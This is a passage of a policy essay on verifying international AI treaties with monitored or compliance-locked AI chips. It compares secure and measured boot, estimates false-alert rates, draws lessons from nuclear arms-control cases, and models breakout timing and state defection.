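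An inspector who visits a missile base to count warheads also learns about its layout and guards. In AI, a rival could learn from a log of every large training run how far ahead the host state was and when its next model might arrive. Daley adds that with better AI tools for analysing monitoring data, the rival would detect more violations but also extract more secrets from the same data. The host state therefore has to consider what its rival might learn from an old log in a few years.

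Blocking could reduce this kind of exposure while creating another that many states would fear more. A chip that blocked forbidden workloads would not need to report permitted ones, so in principle it could reveal less than a chip that logged everything. However, the verifier would still need proof that the lock was working, and the host state would take on the hold-up risk that comes with a foreign lock.

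### Preventive devices in arms control

States do use devices and policies that prevent violations, though usually in ways that leave them in control of their own working equipment.

The closest thing to a compliance-locked chip is the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. Some later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in NATO countries, where allied forces might otherwise have been able to use a weapon without the president's approval. The allies accepted American locks on their territory, but the weapons belonged to the United States, and no treaty gives one nuclear power the codes to another's arsenal.

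Some governments are wary even of locking their own weapons, since a lock that prevents wrongful use can also prevent use they consider legitimate. Britain has not fitted such locks to its submarine-launched missiles, because the crews must be able to fire after an attack has destroyed the government.

Destroying weapons is a more common form of prevention. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated 2,692 missiles. This made those missiles impossible to launch without giving anyone else control over the ones that remained. But a state can build new missiles, so the treaty also needed detection. Woolf notes that each side kept a permanent monitoring presence outside one of the other's missile assembly plants.

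Other rules limit what equipment can do. The SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed only some bombers to carry nuclear cruise missiles. New types of bomber had to differ visibly in ways connected to that function, so satellites could tell them apart. The proposal to give groups of AI chips only slow links to the outside world is similar.

States also try to prevent violations by denying exports. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain criminalised the transfer of nuclear technology during the Second World War and kept strict controls until the mid-1950s. According to the IAEA booklet, such embargoes slowed the spread of sensitive technology but could not stop it. Ten or more countries acquired uranium enrichment technology, even though its details stayed secret after 1955. The booklet also says that embargoes may push states to develop their own supplies outside international monitoring.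 Export controls on AI chips could likewise push states to develop their own chips outside such monitoring.

The most ambitious preventive scheme was the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented in June 1946. An international authority would have owned or managed all potentially dangerous atomic activities, with the power to inspect and license the rest. Some researchers now propose similar licences for AI chips. After the plan failed, inspectors checked what states did with their own plants, first under bilateral agreements and later for the IAEA.

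### The argument for detection

A general case for detection emerges from this history. It has four premises:

1. States keep the power to violate a treaty and to withdraw from it.
2. They will not accept a rival's off switch on equipment they depend on.
3. Good evidence gives the other parties time to respond.
4. The prospect of that response deters violations.

If all four premises hold, monitoring chips should produce reliable evidence and leave governments to act on it. Each premise can be challenged, and some are weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons.

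#### The power to withdraw

A party to the NPT may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Under paragraph 26 of INFCIRC/153, its safeguards agreement ends when it leaves. According to the IAEA booklet, nobody can stop a government from withdrawing once it has decided to, as North Korea later demonstrated. Powerful states have also bargained for the right to withdraw. In 1963 the United States gave up a clause permitting peaceful nuclear explosions in return for Soviet agreement to a withdrawal clause, according to the State Department summary.

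If a compliance-locked chip unlocks when a state withdraws from the treaty, it will delay a determined government only by the notice period. If it stays locked, the state loses much of the benefit of withdrawing and may refuse to join in the first place.

But states sometimes want to bind themselves. Two governments might each prefer mutual restraint to a race, yet keep racing because neither can trust the other's promises about future behaviour. Chips that block violations on both sides could make those promises credible in a way that a record of past behaviour cannot. A government might also want to restrict its successors or its own military. The missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty show that states will accept limits on their future options if their rival does the same.

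States have been much less willing to give a rival continuing control. A state that destroyed its missiles could still rebuild them, though at considerable cost and with a high risk that others would notice. The self-binding argument therefore gives stronger support to locks that make violation slow and visible than to locks that only a foreign government can open.

#### A rival's off switch

During the test-ban talks, Khrushchev objected that the proposed controls would subject Soviet defence to "the will of a third party". At one stage the Soviet Union insisted on a veto over inspections, and it wanted three people rather than a single administrator to run the monitoring system. Paragraph 4 of INFCIRC/153 reflects a milder form of the same concern by requiring inspectors to avoid undue interference in the operation of nuclear plants.

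Nuclear trade is a partial counterexample, because many countries run reactors on foreign fuel or services that a supplier could cut off. The IAEA booklet describes this dependence as one of the main barriers to the spread of nuclear weapons. States will evidently accept something like a foreign off switch if they get enough in return.

When the main suppliers added new conditions to their nuclear exports in the 1970s, many importing countries objected, and in 1980 the IAEA set up a committee to look for ways to make supplies more predictable. A fuel embargo works slowly, because a reactor can keep running on the fuel it already has while its owner looks for another supplier. A lock inside AI chips, by contrast, could stop a whole country's data centres at once. Requiring several states to agree before anyone can use the lock would reduce that danger but not remove it.

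The argument for detecting violations rather than blocking them applies to equipment that the host state needs. It is only a weak objection to secure boot on a separate monitoring device, because the AI chips beside the device can keep working if it refuses to run altered firmware. The verifier loses its readings for a while and asks for an explanation. The device can shut down the AI chips only if its designers allow it to block them.

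#### Time to respond

Nuclear weapons programmes usually give some warning. The IAEA assumes that even a state that already has spent reactor fuel needs one to three months to turn the plutonium in it into metal parts for a weapon. If the evidence is ambiguous, the other parties can raise it privately or in a consultative commission before deciding on stronger action.

AI may leave states less time to respond to a violation. Daley considers an agreement meant mainly to warn each side of the other's large training runs, and finds it plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. If a large enough lead gave one state a decisive and lasting advantage, that state would have no reason to warn its rivals. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse go further and argue that a catastrophe could make any later response useless.

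Faster evidence would help somewhat. An inspector who visits once a month may learn of a training run weeks after it starts, whereas a monitoring chip could report it within hours. The largest runs last for months, so the other parties could learn of a violation well before the model was finished. But their governments would need just as long to interpret the report, consult allies and agree on a response. If a short run or a modest change to an existing model could produce a dangerous model, even an immediate report might come too late.

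This is the best argument for adding some form of blocking. A lock that held for a few weeks could give governments more time, if it could withstand an overt adversary.

#### The prospect of a response

Monitoring can deter violations without being certain to detect them. Woolf explains that avoiding discovery may require a violator to build hidden facilities or alter existing ones, which adds to the cost and can reduce confidence that the weapons will work. According to the IAEA booklet, the risk of detection should be high enough that a state determined to acquire nuclear weapons would choose some other way than secretly diverting monitored material. One such way is to withdraw from the treaty openly. The monitoring would then have succeeded even though the treaty had failed, because everyone would know what was happening.

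The record of responses to violations is discouraging. Woolf writes that during the Cold War, many American analysts believed the United States would do nothing even if it detected Soviet violations, because it lacked either the military means or the political will. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations had not been deterred, citing a new missile and missile-tracking radars. The IAEA booklet concedes that collective sanctions against Italy in the 1930s and Southern Rhodesia in the 1960s were not very effective. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, finds little evidence that the agency has prevented diversion in time.

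These cases show different weaknesses. American satellites spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the treaty limiting missile defences and agreed to dismantle it. Detection and pressure worked in that case, but they took six years. In Iraq, the main failure was one of detection. According to a later IAEA account, the agency had concentrated on material and activities that states declared, and Iraq built its secret weapons programme outside what it had declared, despite a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Reports from monitored AI chips would leave a similar gap around undeclared data centres.

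Successful deterrence is also hard to see, since a state that decides not to cheat rarely announces it, so Roberts's finding does not prove that safeguards have deterred no one. But the argument for detection would be stronger if violators could expect a prompt and severe response.

The parties could decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what would follow from it, as in the agreement Daley imagines. The IAEA booklet suggests that this will be difficult, because states have been very reluctant to specify the penalties they would impose. An operating licence that expires after a breach would penalise it without a new political decision, but states would first have to accept the kind of off switch they have long resisted.

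## False accusations and wrongful shutdowns

A storage fault can corrupt a few bytes of an AI chip's firmware even when nobody has cheated. If the chip uses secure boot, it rejects the corrupted file, and the owner can't use the chip until an engineer reinstalls the firmware. If the chip uses measured boot alone, it may run the corrupted file and report a hash that matches no reference value. The owner might not notice, but the verifier would then have signed evidence that a chip in the host state ran unapproved code.

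A wrongful refusal harms the operator, usually through lost computing time, while an unexplained mismatch harms the host state's government, because its rival may treat the mismatch as a sign of cheating.

### Innocent causes of a mismatch

Several signed versions can pass secure boot, but a verifier using measured boot compares exact hashes, so a good version fails if its hash is missing from the verifier's list.

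| Innocent cause | With secure boot | With measured boot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Storage corrupts the firmware file | The chip does not start | The chip reports an unknown hash, or crashes |
| The operator needs an urgent patch that the treaty's parties have not approved | The chip rejects the patch, so the operator has to keep the flawed version | The patch runs at once, and the chip reports an unknown hash |
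| A technician fits a replacement board with a different firmware version | The chip starts if the version is signed and recent enough | The chip reports an unexpected hash |
| The verifier's reference values are out of date | No effect | Every chip on the new version reports an unexpected hash |

Legitimate changes can easily cause mismatches, as they do with BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. BitLocker can use measured boot to protect the disk's key, which the security chip releases only if the start-up measurements match earlier ones. After an update changes the measurements, Windows has to tie the key to the new values. If this step fails, the owner must enter a long recovery code. In April 2026, an administrator on Microsoft's forum reported an increase in recovery prompts after a round of Secure Boot changes. Another contributor wrote that there was no reliable way to predict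 whether the step would work on a given machine's firmware.

These users' comments don't give a failure rate, but they show that measured boot can also cause wrongful shutdowns if something the owner needs depends on a matching record.

### How many false alerts to expect

In an illustrative case, a million monitored chips each start once a month, and one start in 100,000 produces an innocent mismatch. The chips would start 12 million times a year and produce an average of 120 innocent alerts, or about one every three days.

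If the faults are independent, the standard deviation of the yearly total is the square root of 120, or about 11. A violation that produced one alert on each of ten chips would raise the expected total from 120 to 130, which is well within normal variation. A violation on 1,000 chips would raise it to 1,120, far more than innocent faults would produce.

The verifier might decide to open an inquiry whenever the yearly total reached 153, three standard deviations above the average.

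| Chips in the violation | Expected alerts in the year | Chance that the total triggers an inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 130 | 2% |
| 30 | 150 | 40% |
| 50 | 170 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1,120 | Almost 100% |

Most AI chip violations that could go unnoticed in this noise are too small to matter. Ten chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would need more than three years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, while a thousand chips would need less than 12 days.

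Even a few altered devices matter if they are dedicated monitoring devices. If one network tap covers the traffic of several hundred AI chips, ten altered taps could conceal the work of several thousand chips. The parties would therefore want a much lower rate of innocent mismatches on these devices than on AI chips, which should be achievable because the devices' firmware rarely changes.

The verifier can also look at where and when the alerts occur. If the million chips were spread over 50 equal-sized data centres, each would average 2.4 innocent alerts a year, so ten alerts from one data centre in a week would stand out.

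Hashes can also help distinguish accidental faults from tampering. Random corruption usually produces a different hash each time, while the same altered firmware produces the same hash on every chip. An unapproved patch also produces a repeated hash, but the vendor can identify the patch. The most suspicious result is therefore a group of chips sharing a hash that nobody recognises.

However, innocent faults are not always independent. If the verifier forgot to add a new firmware version to its approved list, a data centre with 20,000 chips could send 20,000 alerts within a month. The parties would need to rule out such an error before treating a sudden increase in alerts as evidence of cheating.

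A single alert is very weak evidence. Suppose a ten-chip violation happens once every 20 years on average. Over that time the verifier would receive about 2,400 alerts with innocent causes and ten from the violation, so an accusation based on one alert would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

### When one mistake stops many chips

If the same 120 faults each caused a wrongful refusal and put a chip out of use for three days, the owners would lose 360 chip-days a year, about one millionth of the fleet's capacity.

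A mistake that affects every chip does far more damage. If a faulty update stopped all one million chips for three days, the loss would equal more than 8,000 years of the isolated faults. Restarting the chips on different days would limit the loss, because about 33,000 would encounter the fault on the first day, and an operator who noticed quickly could stop restarting the others.

False alarms from physical protection could be worse still, because some tamper-responsive enclosures permanently disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne's design goals include infrequent false positives in both tamper detection and workload checks. If one enclosure in 10,000 wrongly disabled its chip each year, owners of a million chips would lose 100 a year, worth $3 million at $30,000 each. They could afford the loss but might find it hard to accept if a rival had helped design the enclosure.

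#### The August 2024 update

On 13 August 2024, Microsoft released a Windows security update that made Secure Boot block old start-up programs with known flaws. The update was supposed to skip computers that also ran Linux, but it failed to detect some customised set-ups. Those computers could no longer start Linux and displayed an error message saying that something had "gone seriously wrong".

Microsoft listed the problem eight days later and removed the setting from the September update. It marked the issue as resolved in May 2025, nine months after the original release.

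Secure Boot enforced the new rule as designed. The mistake was in choosing which machines should receive it. A treaty body that revoked flawed firmware could make the same mistake. A state whose chips stopped might then suspect that a rival had done it on purpose, because an accidental shutdown could look very much like a deliberate refusal to sign an update.

In June 2025 another update stopped some of Microsoft's Surface Hub meeting-room computers from starting. Six days after releasing it, Microsoft issued a replacement that protected machines that had not yet installed the faulty version. Machines that had already failed could not start up to download a repair, so their owners needed a separate recovery procedure.

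#### The certificates that expired in 2026

Secure Boot on most Windows PCs relied on Microsoft certificates from 2011. Notebookcheck gives their expiry dates as 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026.

PCs without the replacement Secure Boot certificates continue to start and to receive ordinary updates after the old certificates expire, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). They can no longer receive new protections for the start-up process, including revocations of flawed programs. Maldonado (2026), in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, reported on 24 October that all four certificates had expired and that PCs without the new ones were still starting.

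Replacing the certificates caused more trouble. Microsoft (2025) had warned that, in a few cases, a PC might fail to start or require a BitLocker recovery code when it received the new ones. By the end of June 2026, Microsoft had paused the replacement on some PCs because of a known fault, and others could not accept it because of hardware or firmware limits (Microsoft, 2026). Some manufacturers no longer supported the affected models.

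Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026) describes a desktop that falsely warned of a changed processor at every restart. Its owner eventually replaced the motherboard. According to Microsoft's *Known issues and resolutions for Secure Boot certificates updates* (2026), some virtual machines on its Azure cloud service could not complete the certificate update because it required coordination with the computers hosting them.

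These failures mostly left the PCs less secure but still working. If the PCs had enforced the expiry date, as the guarantee processor would, every PC whose replacement certificate was paused or blocked would have stopped working when its old certificate expired.

The treaty's parties could reduce this risk by installing replacements months in advance. They could also give groups of devices different expiry dates, so that one mistake would stop only part of the fleet.

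### Who caused the mismatch

Even after ruling out an innocent fault, the verifier cannot tell from the hash who is to blame, because the same firmware produces the same hash whoever installed it. The operator may have altered the firmware to gain computing time, or the host government may have ordered the change. The vendor may have shipped the wrong file or a malicious one. An outsider may have broken into the data centre's update system to make the host state look guilty.

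Other evidence can narrow the possibilities:

- **The signature.** If the file carries the vendor's valid signature, either the vendor signed it or someone stole or misused the vendor's key. An unsigned file could come from anyone able to write to the chip's storage.
- **The location.** Mismatches in one company's data centres suggest that the company or an intruder in its network is responsible. The same unknown file in several unrelated companies' data centres suggests the vendor or the government.
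- **The code.** Firmware that halves the reported operation count would help an operator to cheat. Firmware that changes nothing useful but is certain to trigger an alert looks more like an attempt to incriminate the host.

None of this is conclusive. A careful outsider trying to frame the operator would plant firmware that halves the count, because a cheating operator would use the same kind of firmware.

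A duty to report breaches would suit attestation because the host state can receive the same signed records as the verifier, so it would have little excuse for missing a mismatch. A treaty might give the host state 72 hours to report a mismatch and require it to attach the firmware file and maintenance records.

But a guilty government could meet the deadline by blaming a company for a violation the government itself ordered. The duty is therefore most useful when the report includes evidence the verifier can check, such as access to the staff who installed the file.

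Measured boot alone makes it easier to frame a host state. An outsider only has to get altered firmware onto a few chips, which will then run it and sign reports that record it. With secure boot, the same intrusion would sabotage the chips by stopping them, but it would not produce evidence that the host ran forbidden code. Someone who had extracted a chip's signing key could also forge an incriminating report about firmware the chip had never loaded.

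### The Kara Sea tremor of 1997

In arms control, even good instruments have led to false accusations. On 16 August 1997, seismic stations detected a tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons. Russia had signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests but had not yet ratified it.

*U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997) reports that the United States was already suspicious because satellites had photographed equipment being lowered into the ground at the test site. One analyst called the activity "a dead ringer" for earlier tests.

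About an hour after the tremor, computers at an international monitoring centre in Virginia placed it more than 60 miles from the island. A fuller analysis two days later confirmed this. But a committee chaired by the CIA discarded the signals from the Russian and Swedish stations because it considered their sensors poorly calibrated. It concluded that the tremor was probably at sea but could have been at the test site.

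The CIA's alert to policymakers on 18 August left out this uncertainty. It also gave the coordinates of a past Russian test, an error that officials could not explain. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador and complained strongly, and on 27 August the US government issued a statement about an event "with explosive characteristics". Russia denied the accusation and demanded an apology, according to RFE/RL.

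Evidence that the tremor was not a nuclear test accumulated quickly. Norwegian scientists told the Pentagon on 21 August that it had occurred offshore. British scientists reported in September that it resembled an earthquake in the same sea 11 years earlier. American intelligence agencies found no unusual radioactivity, no sounds of an underwater blast and no sign of drilling.

By early September the CIA-led committee accepted that the tremor had occurred at sea and was unrelated to the test site. On 4 November, 80 days after the tremor, the CIA (1997) said publicly that it was almost certainly not nuclear, but still would not say whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) contrasts this reluctance with the view of many respected seismologists that it was a small earthquake.

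The monitoring centre had the right location within an hour, so better sensors would not have prevented this accusation. The coincidence with activity at the test site made officials too ready to assume a violation, and they were slow to withdraw the charge.

In a large system of monitored chips, innocent mismatch alerts would often coincide with other suspicious evidence. With 120 innocent alerts a year, there is a 73% chance that at least one falls within two days of any given date. If a satellite photographed unusual construction at a data centre, the verifier would probably find a mismatch somewhere in the host state at about the same time. The verifier should therefore check whether the mismatch came from that data centre before connecting the two.

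### The uranium particles found in Iran

An anomaly in Iran took much longer to explain. In June 2003 the IAEA (2003) told Iran that samples from its pilot enrichment plant at Natanz contained particles of highly enriched uranium, which did not fit Iran's declarations. Samples taken in August at another site, the Kalaye Electric Company, also contained enriched particles, according to a later IAEA report.

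One possible explanation for the particles was that Iran had secretly enriched uranium to a high level. Iran said the particles had arrived on imported parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors could not determine which explanation was right with samples from Iran alone, because they needed to know what the particles on the foreign equipment looked like.

An unnamed Western diplomat told the Associated Press that by August 2005 tests had traced the highly enriched uranium on the centrifuge parts to imported equipment (*UN Agency Findings Support Iranian Claims on Uranium*, 2005). The inspectors were more cautious in their own reports. In November, the IAEA was still analysing some of the particles, including samples from a place in another country where Iran said the parts had been stored (IAEA, 2005).

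Those samples showed no trace of nuclear material, possibly because the storage sites had since been renovated. In December 2005 the inspectors sampled a centrifuge that another country had received from the same supply network. The IAEA reported in 2006 that the results, together with earlier ones, supported Iran's account of where most of the highly enriched uranium came from. The origin of some particles remained unexplained. More than four years after the first finding, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007) still listed contamination at a technical university as an open question.

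The explanation cleared Iran of one suspicion but confirmed that it had decided in the 1980s to buy enrichment technology on the black market, a purchase its officials had treated as confidential. Similarly, a host state explaining an unexpected firmware hash might be able to show that the chip took no part in a forbidden training run only by admitting that the operator had obtained replacement parts from a smuggler.

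The decisive samples came from outside the suspected state's control. A verifier could similarly check whether chips in other countries had reported the same unknown hash. If they had done so after installing the same vendor patch, the host state's explanation would be much more credible. A vendor could also keep copies of every firmware file it had released or tested, although a verifier who distrusted the vendor would give them less weight.

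### Responding to ambiguous findings

Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly severe responses to evidence that does not settle whether a state has complied.

The mildest response is a request for clarification. The verifier might ask why a particular chip reported an unknown hash on 3 May, and the host state might reply with a repair record. Baker and colleagues note that studies of arms control recommend permanent consultative commissions for this purpose. They quote Krass, who wanted such a commission to consist of highly qualified experts and to deal promptly and objectively with ambiguities, misunderstandings and technical violations. Its purpose would be to preserve the agreement, so it should not be used to score political points.

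A commission for AI chips could do routine work such as maintaining the list of reference values, agreeing on a normal rate of faults and reviewing repair records. It could also let an operator register the hash of an urgent patch before installing it. The chip would still report a mismatch, but the verifier would already know why, and experts could examine the patch afterwards. This would work with measured boot, but a chip with secure boot would reject the patch until the required parties had signed it.

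Daley imagines a jointly governed technical secretariat with a similar role. It would compare records of chip use with inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggested a violation, it would request managed access, which is an inspection with agreed limits on what the inspectors may see.

If clarification fails, the verifier can investigate the organisation, facility or employees involved. It might temporarily check more chips at random or interview more staff. The host state also has to spend time and money on the investigation, which gives it a reason to keep its records in order and avoid careless mismatches.

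The next response is more intrusive verification. Automated tests might reveal more information than usual, or people might examine material that only programs had checked before. Baker and colleagues would start with the host state's own most relevant employees. In the most extreme case, the verifier would read the host's code directly, and the host would lose its confidentiality.

In an emergency, the verifier could demand a precautionary pause, in which the host state turns off some or all of its AI data centres during the investigation. This would assure the verifier that no violation was continuing in the declared data centres. At $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, a 30-day pause would cost about $29 million for 20,000 chips and about $1.4 billion for all million chips. If the suspicion turned out to be false, the pause would be a wrongful shutdown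 ordered by people rather than caused by a chip.

Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability. These would deter a state from splitting a large violation into many small ones, each too ambiguous to punish. In the million-chip example, a state might try repeated ten-chip violations because each has only a 2% chance of triggering an inquiry.

### What evidence each design leaves

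These responses depend on evidence, and the designs differ greatly in how much they preserve.

| Response | Measured boot alone | Secure boot without a log | Secure boot with logged refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The verifier can ask about a particular chip, date and hash | The verifier may never learn of the fault | The verifier can ask about a particular chip, date and hash |
| Focused investigation | Records show which other chips ran the same file | Inspectors may find stopped chips, if nobody has repaired them | Records show which other chips refused the same file |
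| More intrusive verification | Experts can examine the file if the operator kept it, but may not know what the chip computed | A repair may have overwritten the file | Experts can examine the file if the operator kept it, and the chip never ran it |
| Precautionary pause | The verifier may want one, because unapproved firmware could still be running | The refused file gives no reason for one | The refused file gives no reason for one |

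A hash identifies a file but does not reveal what the file does, so the treaty should require operators to copy any rejected or unrecognised firmware before repairing the chip. This rule would help innocent operators. If the copy matched the reported hash and differed from the approved version only by a few random errors, faulty storage would be a convincing explanation. An engineer who immediately reinstalled the approved firmware would destroy that evidence.

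Logging refusals would fill most of the gap in secure boot. The verifier would learn that someone had tried to load unapproved firmware, but would have no reason to fear that it was running. The two sides could then spend weeks on clarification without giving a violator time to continue. The verifier could also accuse the other side of an attempt at most.

A chip that refuses to run its firmware needs a way to report that. The read-only code could save the rejected firmware's hash in protected memory, and a separate security controller or an approved fallback version of the firmware could sign and send it later. Without either of these, the hash might stay inside a chip that no longer works.

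A log of refusals would also miss an attack that bypassed the signature check, because the chip would not refuse anything. A measurement taken before the check might still record the altered file, which is another reason to combine secure boot with measured boot. An outsider could fill the log with refusals by planting bad firmware, so the verifier would have to investigate who was responsible before accusing the host state of even an attempted violation.

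If a treaty body revoked the wrong firmware version, all of an operator's chips could stop. An accurate log would show that the host state was innocent, but its data centres would remain idle until someone supplied firmware that the chips would accept.

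## How fast an agreement unravels after a breach

Detecting a violation helps the other parties only if they can act before the violator gains an advantage they cannot undo. Three delays have to fit into that period:

time to detect + time to assess + time to respond < breakout time

Detection time runs from the first breach until the verifier has the evidence, including the wait for the next attestation or log. Assessment means ruling out innocent causes and working out who is responsible. A response is complete only when it takes effect, for example when the other parties have restarted their own AI programmes.

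### A three-month training run and a three-day misuse

Suppose an operator begins a forbidden training run that would take 90 days. The chips use approved firmware and log the run accurately, and the verifier collects the logs every week. In a second case, an operator already has a capable model and uses it for three days to attack another state's computer networks, while the chips report every hour.

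| | Three-month training run | Three-day misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 7 days | 1 hour |
| Time to assess | 21 days | 24 hours |
| Time to respond | 30 days | 48 hours |
| Total | 58 days | 73 hours |
| Time until the violator finishes | 90 days | 72 hours |

The training case leaves 32 days to spare, but a slow assessment could easily use them up. The CIA took 80 days to say publicly that the Kara Sea tremor was almost certainly not nuclear. If the treaty's parties took as long to assess the training logs, the total would be 117 days and the operator would already have the model.

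Faster monitoring would barely help in the misuse case, because instant reports would save only an hour. The parties would have to speed up the human steps, mainly by agreeing in advance on an automatic response. That would increase the risk of a wrongful shutdown.

The chips might not detect the misuse. Aarne and Petrie point out that harm often comes from how someone uses the results of a computation rather than from the computation itself. The log might show only a permitted model producing text. A chip designed to block forbidden work would have the same difficulty. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to large-scale uses of AI chips, which include the training run but not the three-day attack.

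The end of a training run is only a rough guide to breakout time. If the other side responded by starting its own 90-day run on day 58, it would finish 58 days after the violator. Whether it could still catch up depends on what the violator could do with its model in those 58 days.

### How much time a lock adds

A compliance-locked chip prevents a race only while the lock holds. To compare locked chips with detection, the parties need to know how long a determined state would take to defeat the lock, counting from when others could first notice the attempt.

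Suppose the 90-day run needs 10,000 locked chips, and the operator's technicians can open and unlock 200 a day. Unlocking them all takes 50 days, but the operator can start training on the first ones immediately. The run requires 900,000 chip-days of work. By day 50 the operator has completed 250,000, and the remaining 650,000 take another 65 days. The run ends on day 115, so the locks delay it by only 25 days, half the time needed to remove them. But inspectors would have had weeks to find the opened devices.

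A firmware flaw that unlocked every chip in an afternoon would reduce the delay to less than a day. Finding the flaw might take years, but if the state found it secretly before the breach, the other parties would have no extra time to respond. A lock therefore gives them the most time if unlocking each chip requires slow physical work that is hard to hide.

### A response window that shrinks

Even a generous response time can become too short during a long pause in AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI systems but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind the leader. If it secretly resumes development, the leader has to detect this and restart before the follower catches up, unless the pause is due to end sooner.

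A follower that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. Its early progress comes mostly from absorbing the leader's methods, which helps less as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that waits longer before cheating can therefore catch up faster, even though the gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed.

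Gan treats detection as random, with a fixed average wait. The last column below applies the same formula to the goal of holding a breach's chance of success to 5%, which is stricter than deterrence.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Longest average wait that still deters cheating (months) | Longest average wait that holds success to 5% (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 4.0 |
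| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 2.9 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 1.9 |

At the start of the pause, only a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter a violation, because a violator who is caught ends up in an open race that it values much less than the agreement. But at that detection rate, a state that cheated anyway, perhaps because its leaders misjudged the odds, would succeed 68% of the time. Parties who fear a catastrophe would probably want the stricter standard.

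A fixed deadline for detection can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a treaty requires the verifier to detect any breach within a year, and the follower starts cheating in month 12. If the verifier discovers this ten months later, it has met the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before the discovery.

Slow responses also shorten the period in which an agreement is worthwhile. In Gan's main example, the monitoring needed for deterrence becomes too expensive after 18.9 months if the leader can restart immediately. If restarting takes two months, the limit falls to 10.9 months. Closely matched rivals have even less time. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months.

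Gan chose the values each country places on the outcomes and took other figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these dates are not forecasts. The model also assumes that the leader loses its strategic position if it is overtaken during the pause. But in the same scenario, the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after the pause ends, so the follower's breach would be decisive only if a temporary lead were useful in itself.

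Locks on the new chips would slow this process, because the chips could not contribute to a secret programme until someone unlocked them.

### Aarne and Petrie's model of defection

The timing inequality shows whether the other side can respond, but a state's decision to cheat also depends on what it expects to gain. Aarne and Petrie model this decision as a game between two major states or blocs already bound by an agreement. Each can comply or secretly break the agreement ("defect"). Once one side detects a defection, it abandons the restrictions too, and an unrestricted race begins.

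The model uses four quantities:

- **U(C)** is the value to each side of the agreement continuing. Aarne and Petrie set it at 1 and measure everything else against it.
- **U(W)** is the value of winning the race, meaning a decisive technological lead without a catastrophe.
- **P(doom)** is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI systems.
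- **P(W|D)** is the probability that a state wins the race, given that it defected first and no catastrophe occurs.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. A state that defects therefore gets U(W) only if the race avoids catastrophe and it wins. The agreement is stable if this gamble is worth less than continuing to cooperate:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the probability of catastrophe is 0.1. Multiplying 1.5 by the 0.9 probability of avoiding catastrophe gives 1.35. Defection therefore makes sense only if P(W|D), the probability of winning given defection, exceeds 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.74, which means odds of winning of roughly three to one.

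Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning might be worth between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their size, but close to 1 to a state that cared only about keeping its current position. For the risk of catastrophe, they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. They expect the risk to be higher without international coordination, and also count lesser catastrophes such as a major war.

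The result is very sensitive to the value of winning. If U(W) is 2, the threshold for P(W|D) falls from 0.74 to 0.56. If U(W) is 3, the threshold is 0.37, so an agreement between equals would fail even if the first to defect gained no advantage.

If the risk of catastrophe is above a certain level, defecting is never worthwhile, however large the head start. The level implied by the inequality is 1 − 1/U(W), or one-third in the main example. Aarne and Petrie print it as 1/U(W), which would be two-thirds. They consider it unrealistic that defecting would never be worthwhile, because a state that was certain to win could slow down and use some of its lead to reduce the danger.

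P(W|D) links the model to the timing inequality because it rises with the defector's head start. With very fast detection, P(W|D) might stay close to 0.5. If each month of head start added five percentage points, it would reach 0.74 after 4.8 months, so detection, assessment and response together would have to take less time than that.

The same calculation applies to joining an agreement. In the main example, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would value the race at 1.08, slightly more than the agreement. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 17%, or if concessions from the other side made the agreement worth more than 1.08 to it.

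### Ready chips and one-sided escapes

Aarne and Petrie apply the model to two kinds of agreement. In the first, chips only provide evidence of compliance. In the second, they enforce a shared set of rules that no state can change alone.

Under a detection-only agreement, both sides keep large numbers of unrestricted chips. They can therefore respond quickly to a breach, which keeps P(W|D) low, but the same chips could make the race that follows sudden and dangerous. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips in one data centre, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the agreement collapsed, the state could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. If the chips were locked and technicians could unlock 200 a day, the same run would take about 108 days. Aarne and Petrie note that a more dangerous race could also make states more reluctant to start one.

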